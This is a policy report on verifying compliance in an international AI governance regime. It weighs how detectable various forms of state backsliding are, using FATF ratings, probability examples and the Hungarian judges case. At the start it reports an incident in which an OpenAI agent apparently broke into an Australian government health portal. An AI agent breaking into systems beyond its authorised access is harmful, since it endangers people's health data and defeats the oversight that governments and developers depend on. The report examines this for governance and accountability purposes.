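In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review whose findings it did not publish. It promised a regulator with significant penalties and said it would consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes one option, an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. As with the similar offence in Britain's Bribery Act, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the break-in. The review also suggested protecting firms that report promptly. This would be sensible, but other members would need to know the terms in advance,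 because they could otherwise mistake an agreed protection for a quietly dropped case.

If the law passes in 2027, Australia could act against a foreign developer without waiting for the developer's home state, as the United States did with BAE. The United States might retaliate, since it has already criticised Australia's rules for social media companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australian investigators would also need the agent's logs from OpenAI, and if the company refused, they would have to ask the American authorities for help.

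## Which forms can be detected, proved and caught in time

People who call a breach "detectable" may mean that outsiders can see something has changed, that they can show the change breaks an obligation, or that they can do both early enough to limit the harm. In the Australian portal incident, Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI's message, but only 84 days after it happened, and there was no American breach to prove because there was no treaty.

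Research on AI verification has mostly examined whether outsiders would detect a violation, and how soon. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, look for methods that would very probably reveal a violation before a state gained a meaningful advantage from unauthorised work. This standard suits the paper's subject, hidden data centres and training runs, because whoever finds one already knows that the agreement forbids it. It suits the slower forms less well, because everyone may accept the facts and still disagree about whether they amount to a breach.

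The ratings below are judgements drawn from the older cases, because no AI regime exists to test them.

| Form | Can outsiders see it? | Can they show a breach? | Can they act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened regulator | Usually. Budgets, vacancies and staff numbers are mostly public | Rarely, unless the agreement sets a minimum, because governments choose their own budgets | Usually. The decline takes years, though audits lag behind it |
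| Captured licensing | Rarely. Licences keep coming, and outsiders found Volkswagen's excess emissions by accident | Rarely. Incompetence and honest agreement leave much the same record | Often not. Customers are already using the model |
| Shrinking compute reports | Yes, if chip makers give their sales figures to the international body | Often for a late or missing report, rarely for a new counting method | Yes for a gradual decline, no for a single month-long run |
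| Covert training run | Large sites probably, small ones rarely | Yes for the run itself, less easily for the state's part in it | Mainly while the site is under construction |
| Lax enforcement | Partly. A suspended case is visible, but a case that nobody opened is not | Rarely. Prosecutors have discretion, and comparisons need many cases | Seldom for the first victim, sometimes for the next |

### Easy to see, hard to prove

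The forms that are easiest to see may be the hardest to call a breach, and vice versa. A weakened regulator fits this pattern well. Journalists could report the American centre's small budget and lack of a director without an inspector's help, but a government in that position can always answer that it has other priorities and that the remaining staff can cope.

If inspectors catch an undeclared training run above the threshold, the violation is hard to dispute. But they will usually find weaker evidence, such as a small building with too many cooling towers or 10 megawatts of unexplained power use. The owner can say that it mines cryptocurrency or that its training stayed below the threshold, and the owner holds the logs that would settle the question. Even proof of a run doesn't establish whether the government knew about it. Proof can also come decades after the first signs of a violation.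 The collapse of the humpback population was visible by 1962, but outsiders could not prove that the Soviet Union was responsible until 1993.

Captured licensing does not fit the pattern, because it is hard both to see and to prove. That probably makes it the most difficult of the five forms for other members to deal with, unless they have the right to retest a licensed model. Compute reporting departs from the pattern in the other direction. When manufacturers' sales figures disagree with a member's reported total, outsiders can see and measure the gap, and if the agreement requires complete reports, the gap is also most of the proof of a breach.

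How hard a breach is to prove depends heavily on how negotiators write the duty. The EU states without an AI authority in November 2026 were clearly in breach, because the AI Act required them to name one by a certain date. Breach of a duty to maintain "adequate capacity" is much harder to prove. If the agreement instead required at least one staff-year per model, an auditor could divide staff-years by models to prove that the shrunken regulator in the earlier example was in breach. But a government can meet such a requirement without serving its purpose, for instance by hiring 40 people who have never tested a model.

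The time members have to respond depends on the form. They have to notice the problem, establish what it is and agree on a response before the harm occurs. Suppose these steps take 30, 60 and 90 days, or 180 days in total. That is about six times as long as 10,000 H100s would need for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but well within the 18 months that builders might need for the site, and quick compared with the five years over which a regulator might lose its staff. Real institutions are often slower. ICAO needed five months to go from auditing Thailand to publishing a red flag, and Ireland took almost ten years to fine Facebook's parent company. The slow forms also do harm that members cannot undo, because each model that an understaffed regulator approves after a superficial test reaches users that year, whatever auditors find later.

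### Scoring laws and results separately

If practice can decline while the law stays the same, a regime needs a way to grade practice. Since 2013, FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, has rated jurisdictions' laws and results separately, based on reviews by officials from other jurisdictions. The results include whether supervisors oversee banks properly and whether money launderers are convicted.

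FATF's table of 26 May 2026 covers the first seven countries that FATF and its regional partners assessed under a revised method. In the count below, "compliant" and "largely compliant" are passes for laws, and "high" and "substantial" effectiveness are passes for results.

| Country | Laws passed (of 40) | Results passed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
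| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

The seven countries passed 261 of 280 ratings for laws (93 per cent) and 43 of 77 for results (56 per cent). Austria and Latvia have the same score for laws, but Latvia passed ten of the ratings for results and Austria passed three. Seven countries are too few to represent the world. The table also predates the reports on Canada and Türkiye, which FATF (2026) adopted in June and planned to publish in the autumn.

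The wider figures show a larger gap between law and practice. Of the 120 countries in the review by FATF (2022), 52 per cent had adequate laws for revealing who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were substantially effective at it. Ten per cent supervised banks and other businesses effectively. The review attributed this to a "tick box" approach, in which countries pass laws without attending to results. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Basel AML Index 2024* (2024), a risk ranking that uses FATF's data, found that compliance on paper had risen by 12 percentage points since 2013, while average effectiveness had fallen from 30 per cent in 2021 to 28 per cent. According to Investment Officer, the 2025 edition found that the gap persisted.

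Part of this gap comes from the way FATF rates countries. When a country amends its laws, a follow-up report can raise its legal ratings, but its ratings for results normally stay the same until the next full evaluation, even if its practice has improved. The average also changes as evaluators add new countries, so a fall of two points does not show that any particular country got worse.

Enforcement scores are especially low. The Basel Institute on Governance put the effectiveness of investigations, prosecutions and sanctions at 20 per cent, the lowest of the areas it compared. In 2025 FATF reported that 69 per cent of assessed jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people who finance terrorism. Few governments want to protect such people, so lack of skill and money must explain much of this. An AI regime should therefore expect weak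 enforcement even from members that do not want to favour their own firms.

FATF's most useful rule for an AI regime is that a country must demonstrate that it is taking effective action (*Handout 5th Round Methodology*). Under a similar rule, an AI regulator that could not produce its inspection records would get a low rating without anybody having to prove neglect or bad faith. The agreement could then require a review if a country's rating fell by, say, two grades from its accession baseline. This would sometimes be unfair to a small state that does the work but keeps poor records.

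The rule cannot do much about covert runs, because a member can show that it inspected 50 data centres but cannot show in the same way that no hidden one exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists this lopsided burden of proof among the main challenges for AI agreements.

Ratings also have to be frequent enough to show a decline. Belgium's last two FATF evaluations appeared in April 2015 and December 2025. FATF has promised a much shorter cycle, but even a rating every five years would miss an AI regulator that lost most of its evaluators in two years.

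### What one warning sign is worth

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a regime has 200 members and ten of them, or 5 per cent, are backsliding. A warning sign, such as a year without published test results, appears in 80 per cent of the backsliders and 10 per cent of the rest. On average, eight backsliders and 19 of the other 190 members will show the sign. A member that shows it therefore has about a 30 per cent chance (8 ÷ 27) of being a backslider. Although the sign is eight times as common among backsliders, most alarms are false because honest members far outnumber them.

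A second sign, independent of the first and equally reliable, would appear in an average of 6.4 of the eight backsliders and 1.9 of the 19 others. The probability that a member showing both signs is backsliding is therefore 6.4 ÷ 8.3, or about 77 per cent. The share of members that are backsliding to begin with matters as much as the signs: if it were 20 per cent, one sign alone would give a probability of 67 per cent. Downs and his co-authors would expect more quiet breaches of a deeper agreement, so a member showing the same sign should be more likely to be backsliding in a regime like MIRI's than in a shallow one.

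Two signs are independent in this sense if, among honest members and among backsliders, showing one does not make a member more likely to show the other. Signs drawn from a single government's figures are seldom independent. A ministry may take the number of evaluations and the hours spent on them from one database, so a single clerical error would distort both. Suppose that half the time the second sign repeats the first. Among members that showed the first sign, 90 per cent of backsliders and 55 per cent of honest members would then show the second. The second sign would raise the probability that a member is backsliding only from 30 to about 41 per cent. If it always repeated the first, the probability would stay at 30 per cent.

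The problem is worse when the figures look good. In the example, a member that doesn't show the first sign has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being a backslider, and a second, independent check that also found nothing would lower this to about 0.3 per cent. But an office that wants to hide a decline will adjust both figures, much as the Soviet fleets reported extra fin whales to make their totals look plausible. Two clean reports from one ministry may therefore be hardly more reassuring to the other members than one. If the ministry is falsifying its reports, the example's assumption that the sign appears in 80 per cent of backsliders no longer holds, and even the first clean report means little.

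Evidence from different sources can also have a common cause. An election may leave posts empty, delay reports and postpone inspections all at once, without any lasting decline. A single trick can also hide several physical traces. Wasil and colleagues list putting a data centre inside a power plant, which masks its electricity use, as one way to evade monitoring. It would probably mask the heat as well, since power plants give off a great deal of their own. Wasil and colleagues argue that the strengths of some methods can cover the weaknesses of others, but this is true only if one trick doesn't defeat several of them.

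The most valuable second sign therefore comes from a source the suspected government does not control. Five of the ten methods in the paper need little or no permission from that government: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Another country's export records and an employee's testimony would rarely be wrong for the same reason.

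### How one form hides another

This report has discussed the five forms separately, but in practice each makes others easier. A regulator that has lost its engineers has to rely on the developer's own tests, which helps the developer get the licences it wants. If the regulator also stops comparing chip reports with sales records, firms can leave chips out of their reports, and those chips could then supply a hidden site. Leniency towards the first firm caught hiding chips leads others to expect the same treatment.

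If a member's fully staffed regulator has a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden training project on its territory, its chance of finding the project within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. If the regulator decays until the yearly chance is 5 per cent, the three-year chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. A gradual decline, with chances of 20, 12 and 5 per cent in successive years, gives about 33 per cent. The inputs are again illustrative, and the calculations treat the years as independent.

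The chance of detection falls less as a member's regulator decays if there are ways to find the project that do not rely on that regulator. If foreign intelligence agencies and an international inspectorate together have a separate 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, the chance that it is found within three years is about 63 per cent with a healthy regulator and 37 per cent with a decayed one.

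When a regulator has decayed, its failure to find a hidden project is also weaker evidence that none exists. Suppose members put the chance of a hidden project at 10 per cent, and three years then pass without a discovery. Under the healthy regulator, with no outside help, they should lower their estimate to about 5 per cent. Under the decayed one, they should lower it only to about 9 per cent. In both cases the government could truthfully say that its regulator had found nothing.

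A state that runs a large secret project usually has to breach several other duties to hide it, for example by falsifying or neglecting its chip inventory and electricity records, and each breach gives outsiders another chance to notice. The loss of evaluators is the easiest change to see, and it makes a secret project, which is the hardest to see, more likely to go undiscovered. Other members therefore have good reason to respond to staff cuts with questions, help or extra inspections, even if they could never prove that the cuts were a breach.

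### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Governments must decide how much certainty they need, because these calculations cannot settle whether 77 per cent is enough to justify a sanction or a 14 per cent chance of discovery is enough to justify signing. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

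Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that easing one verification problem in AI can worsen another. He gives the example of an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor every training run above a threshold. To check compliance, monitors might need data on chips, the connections between them, network traffic and the training work itself. The same data would show a rival how quickly the other side could mobilise its computing power and how its best laboratory operates. A state that fears this will restrict access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home can cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets. Better AI tools speed up this cycle, because software that finds forbidden runs in power and chip records can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them. A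 rival could also store the records and analyse them when better software exists.

The separate steps have good historical support. During the test-ban debate, opponents stressed that a state could muffle an underground explosion in a large cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. States also often agree to no checks at all, and Uppsala University (2026), which found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, called this a political choice. But Daley does not describe a case in which better instruments set off the whole cycle and made an agreement impossible. He also assumes that both governments value early warning. If one of them expects a lead in AI to be decisive and lasting, it has little reason to accept monitoring, however well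 the monitoring protects its secrets.

Harack (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. Daley thinks this describes only half of what the tools do, but he does not reject them. He wants monitoring systems to have what he calls filterability, meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed.

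A design from MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, comes close to part of this. Devices on the network record the traffic between chips, and the operator commits to those records before any check begins. Separate computers with no outside connection then examine random samples, and only their verdict would need to leave the building. In principle this answers much of Daley's worry about inspectors, although nobody has shown that it would withstand a hostile state. No device can limit what intelligence agencies infer from satellites, job advertisements and published research.

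Arms inspectors have checked compliance before without seeing everything a country wanted to keep secret. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk until 2001. They could X-ray part of certain canisters, which was enough to check that the missile inside was not a banned SS-20 without opening the canister. It is much easier to check the size of a missile stage without revealing other secrets than to check the purpose of a training run, so the precedent shows only that this approach can work for a simple question.

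Daley advises testing the doubts early, with methods both sides have agreed on beforehand, so that opponents find it harder to invent a new technical objection each time a deal comes close. The scientists who developed the monitoring system for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests spent two decades on such work. Daley accepts that there isn't that much time with AI, and suggests short rounds of testing that governments, laboratories and chip makers could begin unofficially. He also insists on checks during training, because a regime that discovers a run after somebody has copied the finished model is too late to give a warning.

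Of the five forms, his argument is strongest for covert runs and compute reporting, where the evidence sits inside data centres, and for licensing, where a second examiner needs access to the model. Baker and colleagues share the concern about secrets and add that verification could concentrate power in whoever controls it. But a regulator's budget, vacancies, inspection hours, and case opening and closing dates reveal very little about how to build a model. Members could demand these records from the first day without waiting for tamper-proof devices, and a government that refused would struggle to blame trade secrets.

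## Which forms resemble rule-of-law backsliding

Since about 2010, scholars of domestic politics have studied elected governments that weakened courts, election offices and other checks on their power without abolishing them. A government that deprived its AI regulator of resources while leaving the law in place would be using the same method. If some failures of an AI regime work this way, that research could help other members recognise them early.

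### What the term means

Under the rule of law, the state has to obey the law as its citizens do, and independent courts can make it do so. *What is Rule of Law Backsliding?* (Laurent Pech and Kim Lane Scheppele, Verfassungsblog, 2018) defines backsliding as a process in which elected authorities deliberately carry out plans to "systematically weaken, annihilate or capture internal checks on power", with the aim of dismantling the liberal democratic state and keeping the governing party in office for the long term.

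Governments that erode the rule of law usually do so by lawful means. Scheppele (2025) observes in *Rights into Structures* that today's autocrats rarely jail or torture opponents on a large scale, because courts know how to recognise that. They win an election, often fairly the first time, and then change technical rules, such as who appoints judges or which cases a court may hear, so that the institutions remain but no longer serve their purpose.

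Governments also borrow rules from respected democracies. In Germany, constitutional judges need a two-thirds vote in parliament, which normally forces rival parties to agree on candidates. Hungary adopted the same rule after its disproportionate election law gave a single party, Fidesz, two-thirds of the seats in 2010. Fidesz could therefore choose every constitutional judge alone and accuse its critics of double standards, since they admired the same procedure in Germany. Scheppele calls a state built this way a "Frankenstate", because its parts are each normal somewhere but monstrous in combination.

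Small steps are the other common feature. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, who studied sixteen cases from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States, argue that gradual abuses of power divide and disorient the opposition. This makes sense because each change affects only some people, and the others can reasonably say it is not yet serious enough to fight over. By the time they agree that it is, they may have lost the court or newspaper they needed to fight back.

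But backsliding does not always happen in small steps. Pech and Scheppele write that new autocrats move quickly against courts, the media and the police, and the best-known Hungarian example happened all at once.

### The Hungarian judges

Since 1869, Hungarian judges had been able to serve until age 70. In 2011 the Fidesz majority lowered the limit to 62, effective 1 January 2012. Halmai (2017), in *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges*, estimates that this forced out around 274 judges, about a tenth of the judiciary. The change affected senior judges much more because they tend to be older, and it removed four of the five appeal-court presidents and 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges. The head of a new national office, created by the same majority, then had the main say over new appointments.

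Three courts ruled against parts of these changes. In July 2012 Hungary's Constitutional Court annulled the new age limit retroactively, but by then all the affected judges had left, and the ruling did not reinstate them. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán said the next day that the system would stay.

The EU's highest court followed with a ruling on 6 November 2012, after an expedited procedure of five months. It treated the case as age discrimination, according to its press release, *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges constitutes unjustified* (2012), and did not rule on judicial independence. Hungary had cut judges' retirement age by eight years at once, without giving them time to prepare, while planning to raise the general pension age by three years. The court accepted that the government's stated aims, a uniform retirement age and more openings for young lawyers,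 were legitimate.

Hungary changed the law in March 2013 so that dismissed judges could return, take a year's salary as compensation, or join a reserve. But a judge who had held an administrative post, such as a court presidency, could reclaim it only if it was still vacant. According to Halmai, all 164 judges who sued won. Fifty-six, about a fifth of the 274, asked for their jobs back and got them, but most of the leading posts had already gone to others. Some of the rest presumably preferred the money or retirement. The share of judges who returned may be slightly higher than a fifth, because the European Commission (2013) included public prosecutors in the 274. The Commission closed its case in November 2013, satisfied that Hungarian law now complied.

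The third court dealt with András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court. He had criticised the government's changes, and he was too young to be removed by the new age limit. The new constitution renamed his court and ended his term three and a half years early. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated his rights, but it could not reinstate him.

Hungary obeyed the EU court's judgment against its lower retirement age for judges, but the government kept much of what it had gained. The court objected mainly to the speed of the change, so a government that lowered the age over ten years might well have won. This gives a careful government a legal reason to make such changes gradually.

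The judges' case also shows why an AI regime might want the power to suspend a change while reviewing it. The European Court of Human Rights has this power, and in three Polish cases it ordered that judges be reinstated until it could decide. An AI agreement could keep the dismissed head of a regulator in post until auditors had examined the reasons for the dismissal.

### Testing the five forms

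| Form | Does the government act deliberately? | Is it lawful at home? | Are the steps small? | Is the target a check on power? | Can it borrow respectable rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened regulator | Often, though a shortage has the same effect | Yes | Usually | On firms, and only sometimes on the government | Easily |
| Captured licensing | Not necessarily, since firms take the initiative | Mostly | Usually | On firms | Easily |
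| Shrinking compute reports | Yes if it narrows the rule, no if the threshold drifts | Narrowing is, false reporting usually isn't | Usually | It keeps information from the check | Easily |
| Lax enforcement | Sometimes | Usually, within prosecutors' discretion | Case by case, or in one order | When ministers override prosecutors | Sometimes |
| Covert training run | Yes if the state runs it | Possibly, if the state can classify it | No | It avoids the check | Rarely |

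Weakening the regulator most closely resembles rule-of-law backsliding, because budget cuts and vacancies are lawful and each one looks routine. A government could also build a "Frankenstate" of AI rules by combining arrangements that each have serious defenders where they operate. It could copy Britain's AI institute, which has no statutory powers, let developers assess their own models, as many jurisdictions do, and adopt the Illinois system, in which the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Together, these arrangements would leave no official able to stop a model.

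The resemblance is weaker in the kind of institution being undermined. A constitutional court can strike down what the government does, whereas an AI regulator mostly restrains companies, so a government that weakens the regulator is usually freeing firms rather than itself. The exceptions are projects that the government runs or buys, which the regulator may be the only outsider allowed to inspect. The other members of the regime also depend on the regulator to hold the state to its promise, so for them it does serve as an internal check on the state.

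Ordinary policy changes can look much like backsliding. Haggard told Gultasli, in *Prof. Haggard*, that a radical programme is a legitimate part of democracy, and that the worry begins when a leader wants to dismantle democratic institutions to achieve it. A government that thinks AI rules are too strict can say so and ask the other members to amend them. If it instead leaves the rules in place and removes the evaluators, it avoids having to persuade members who might have refused.

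Captured licensing resembles rule-of-law backsliding less than its name suggests. Pech and Scheppele use "constitutional capture" for a ruling party that takes over the bodies meant to restrain it. In regulatory capture, as Carpenter and Moss use the term, an industry does the capturing, and the government may not have planned it or even noticed. Congress passed the American law that pushed the FAA to delegate more work, but the law loosened control over manufacturers, not over Congress. The resemblance becomes close when a government installs a loyal licensing chief to favour a national champion, although the regulator has then also lost its independence.

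Weakening compute reporting partly resembles rule-of-law backsliding, most clearly when a member borrows another jurisdiction's rule to justify the change. A member that raised its reporting threshold from the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP to the 10²⁶ chosen by both the Biden administration and Illinois could call the change harmonisation. Falsified reports, like Greece's deficit figures, are different because they rely more on deceit than on law. Drift also differs, because it can happen without any decision.

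Haggard mentions an argument in the United States that legislatures should stop delegating technical rule-making to expert agencies, or delegate it only within very narrow limits. This troubles him because judges would end up ruling on matters they lack the knowledge to decide. In an AI regime, requiring parliament to vote on every new compute threshold would look democratic but could leave the threshold years out of date.

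Lax enforcement also partly resembles rule-of-law backsliding. Britain's decision to halt the BAE inquiry involved an elected government, a lawful power and an independent prosecutor. But it was a single, conspicuous decision, and British courts could still review it. The American pause in bribery enforcement was equally public. When a regulator quietly lets a series of cases lapse, the change does happen in small steps, but there is often no evidence that anybody planned it.

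Covert training runs don't much resemble rule-of-law backsliding, because they depend on concealment, while Orbán's government published its changes as law. The only similar part is the legal preparation, such as widening the definition of military secrets to keep inspectors out. But a government that had already captured its courts would find it easier to hide a training run, because whistleblowers need independent courts to protect them.

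The definition covers only elected governments, so the comparison does not fit members whose governments were not chosen in a competitive vote. China, which would be among the most important members of any AI regime, is one of them. Other scholars apply the term more widely, to any political regime whose democratic qualities decline, but countries whose courts were never independent have less rule of law to lose.

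### Do the two declines happen together?

Existing rule-of-law indices may be an unreliable warning sign of problems at AI regulators. *Rule-of-Law Backsliding* (2025) uses World Justice Project surveys of the public and legal experts in 102 countries, collected between 2015 and 2022. Scores for limits on government power fell by 5.1 per cent on average, and scores for fundamental rights by 6.7 per cent. Scores for state capacity, which include how well regulators, police and courts function, fell by only 0.3 per cent.

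In most countries where the rule of law declined, regulators kept working about as well as before, which makes sense because an autocrat may still want clean water and an efficient tax office. The exceptions were countries where everything declined sharply. The scores measure perceptions and do not cover AI regulators separately, so they cannot show that AI regulators would be spared. They suggest, however, that a member could lose its independent courts and keep a competent AI regulator, or the reverse.

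### An alarm that never sounds

Small steps can also defeat an auditor who compares each year only with the one before. Suppose auditors measure a member's oversight each year, for example as the hours its evaluators spend testing models, and raise an alarm if it falls by 10 per cent or more in a year. If the government lets it fall by 8 per cent a year, they never raise the alarm, but after *t* years only 0.92ᵗ of the original oversight remains.

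| Year | Oversight left (accession = 100) | Fall since last year | Fall since accession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 84.6 | 8% | 15% |
| 3 | 77.9 | 8% | 22% |
| 4 | 71.6 | 8% | 28% |
| 5 | 65.9 | 8% | 34% |
| 6 | 60.6 | 8% | 39% |

Suppose a member's oversight shrinks by about 8 per cent each year. Auditors who flag only drops of 10 per cent or more from the previous year would never flag this decline, although 39 per cent of the oversight would be gone after six years. If they compared each year with the level at accession instead, the same 10 per cent threshold would flag it in the second year.

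Comparing against the baseline also works better when measurements are imprecise. If each year's figure has a typical error of 5 points, the difference between two years has a typical error of about 7 (5 × √2). A single fall of 8 points could easily be measurement error, but a fall of 39 could not.

Members must keep the baseline fixed, because a moving one can hide a long decline. Suppose they review each other every three years, raise an alarm at a fall of 25 per cent, and reset the baseline each time. A member that fell 22 per cent between reviews would never trigger the alarm, however far it had fallen in total. Updating the baseline may be sensible when the rules have changed, but a declining member would also ask for an update.

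A fixed trigger for review helps with the divisions that Haggard and Kaufman describe. Suppose five other members would object once oversight had fallen by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent respectively, and four must object to open a review. The review would open in the seventh year, when oversight had fallen by 44 per cent. If the agreement opened a review automatically at 20 per cent below the baseline, it would begin in the third year, and nobody would have to persuade the more patient governments.

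Baselines also have a drawback, because a government that expects auditors to hold it to its staffing on the day it joined has a reason to join with a small regulator. The agreement therefore also needs a minimum staffing level. Auditors should measure hours per model as well as total hours. If total hours fall by 8 per cent a year and the number of models rises by 25 per cent, hours per model fall by 26 per cent in the first year (0.92 ÷ 1.25 = 0.736), which would trigger even the yearly alarm immediately.

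### Where the comparison breaks down

The governments that Pech and Scheppele describe want to stay in power. A government that neglects its obligations under an AI regime would more often want its companies to earn more or its army to keep up with a rival. This difference in motive affects which remedies might work. A ruling party that would lose office if the courts were independent again may accept severe penalties to keep control of them, but a government that is protecting a company may give way when that company loses access to foreign markets, much as Mexico and Thailand worked to recover their aviation ratings.

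When the motive is commercial, the opposition may share it. In Greece, newly elected governments had every reason to expose their predecessors' deficit figures. If all the main parties want their country's laboratories to win, a new government may not expose its predecessor's breaches.

An AI regulator that loses 39 per cent of its capacity through neglect, as hiring freezes and higher salaries elsewhere thin its staff, is as weak as one that loses the same share because a minister set out to ruin it. Pech and Scheppele's definition of backsliding covers only deliberate plans, which is reasonable when the question is whether to condemn a government. But if other members of an AI regime looked for a plan in a case of neglect, they would find none and might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to discuss. The Hungarian case is therefore more useful for understanding how a check can fail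 than for understanding why.

AI may also change faster than anyone reviews it. The Hungarian case took 22 months from the Commission's first legal step to the closing of the file, which was quick for an international dispute but still too slow to save most of the court presidencies. In the three years between two reviews, 10,000 H100s could complete 37 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. No later government could recall a model that other people had copied, whereas a later Hungarian government could at least appoint better judges.

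### New EU members that complied better than old ones

Ulrich Sedelmeier's *After Conditionality* (2008) found that almost all the post-communist countries that entered the European Union in 2004 had better records on EU law in their first four years than almost all the older members, judging by the Commission's infringement cases. This is evidence against the view that states relax once they have joined. Before these countries joined, the EU could refuse to admit them if they had not adopted its laws, and afterwards it had no threat of comparable force. If that threat had been the main reason for compliance, their compliance should have worsened after they joined.

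Part of this result comes from the measure used. Infringement cases cover only the breaches that the Commission notices and decides to pursue, and it notices a missing law more easily than a law nobody applies. Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib, who studied labour-law directives in four of the new members, found in the same year that governments often passed the required laws and then failed to enforce them. Hungary after 2012 shows the problem even more clearly, because the Commission could legitimately close its case on the judges.

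Four years is also a short time. Hungary was one of the countries in Sedelmeier's study, and Fidesz won its two-thirds majority two years after he published it. According to Pech and Scheppele, EU institutions had long assumed that checks before accession would rule out backsliding by members, and were late to notice it.

Still, the finding counts against treating decline as the normal result of joining. Sedelmeier attributed the good records partly to the administrative capacity these countries had built to qualify. An AI regime with a demanding entrance examination might gain the same lasting benefit, especially from members that mainly lack skilled staff. The examination would protect the regime much less against a government that later decided not to comply.

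### Is there a global decline at all?

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, dispute the common claim that democracy is declining everywhere. Many reports of a global decline rely on experts' judgements, such as whether an election was free and fair, so Little and Meng looked at facts that need little judgement. Ruling parties have lost elections at a roughly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times, seriously tried to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. More journalists were jailed, but fewer were murdered.

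Little and Meng suggest that alarming news coverage may have made the experts harsher over time. They accept that leaders may instead have switched to methods that objective indicators miss, but think those who claim a global decline should have to prove it. They do not deny that particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have backslid.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, the largest of the expert-based projects, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They report testing for growing pessimism among their experts and finding no evidence of it. They also question whether Little and Meng's index measures democracy. Its correlation with V-Dem's own index is a moderate 0.56 among countries that score low on V-Dem's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.16 among more democratic countries. The more democratic countries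 have the most democracy to lose, so an index that barely tracks the differences between them could miss the early stages of a decline.

Although Knutsen and colleagues are defending their own data, their other main finding fits the arithmetic above. Changes over a single year show no clear global trend, but 32 countries clearly declined between 2012 and 2022, and only 11 clearly improved.

If backsliding is rarer than the headlines suggest, members of an AI regime should start by assuming that few of their partners are backsliding when they interpret a warning sign. Auditors' ratings could also drift for the reason Little and Meng suspect. After a widely reported incident such as the Australian break-in, auditors might judge every regulator more harshly, including those that had not changed. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues propose a way to test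 democracy ratings using only easily observable features. Members could similarly check whether auditors' ratings move with vacancies, inspection hours and refused licences, and ask for reasons when they do not.
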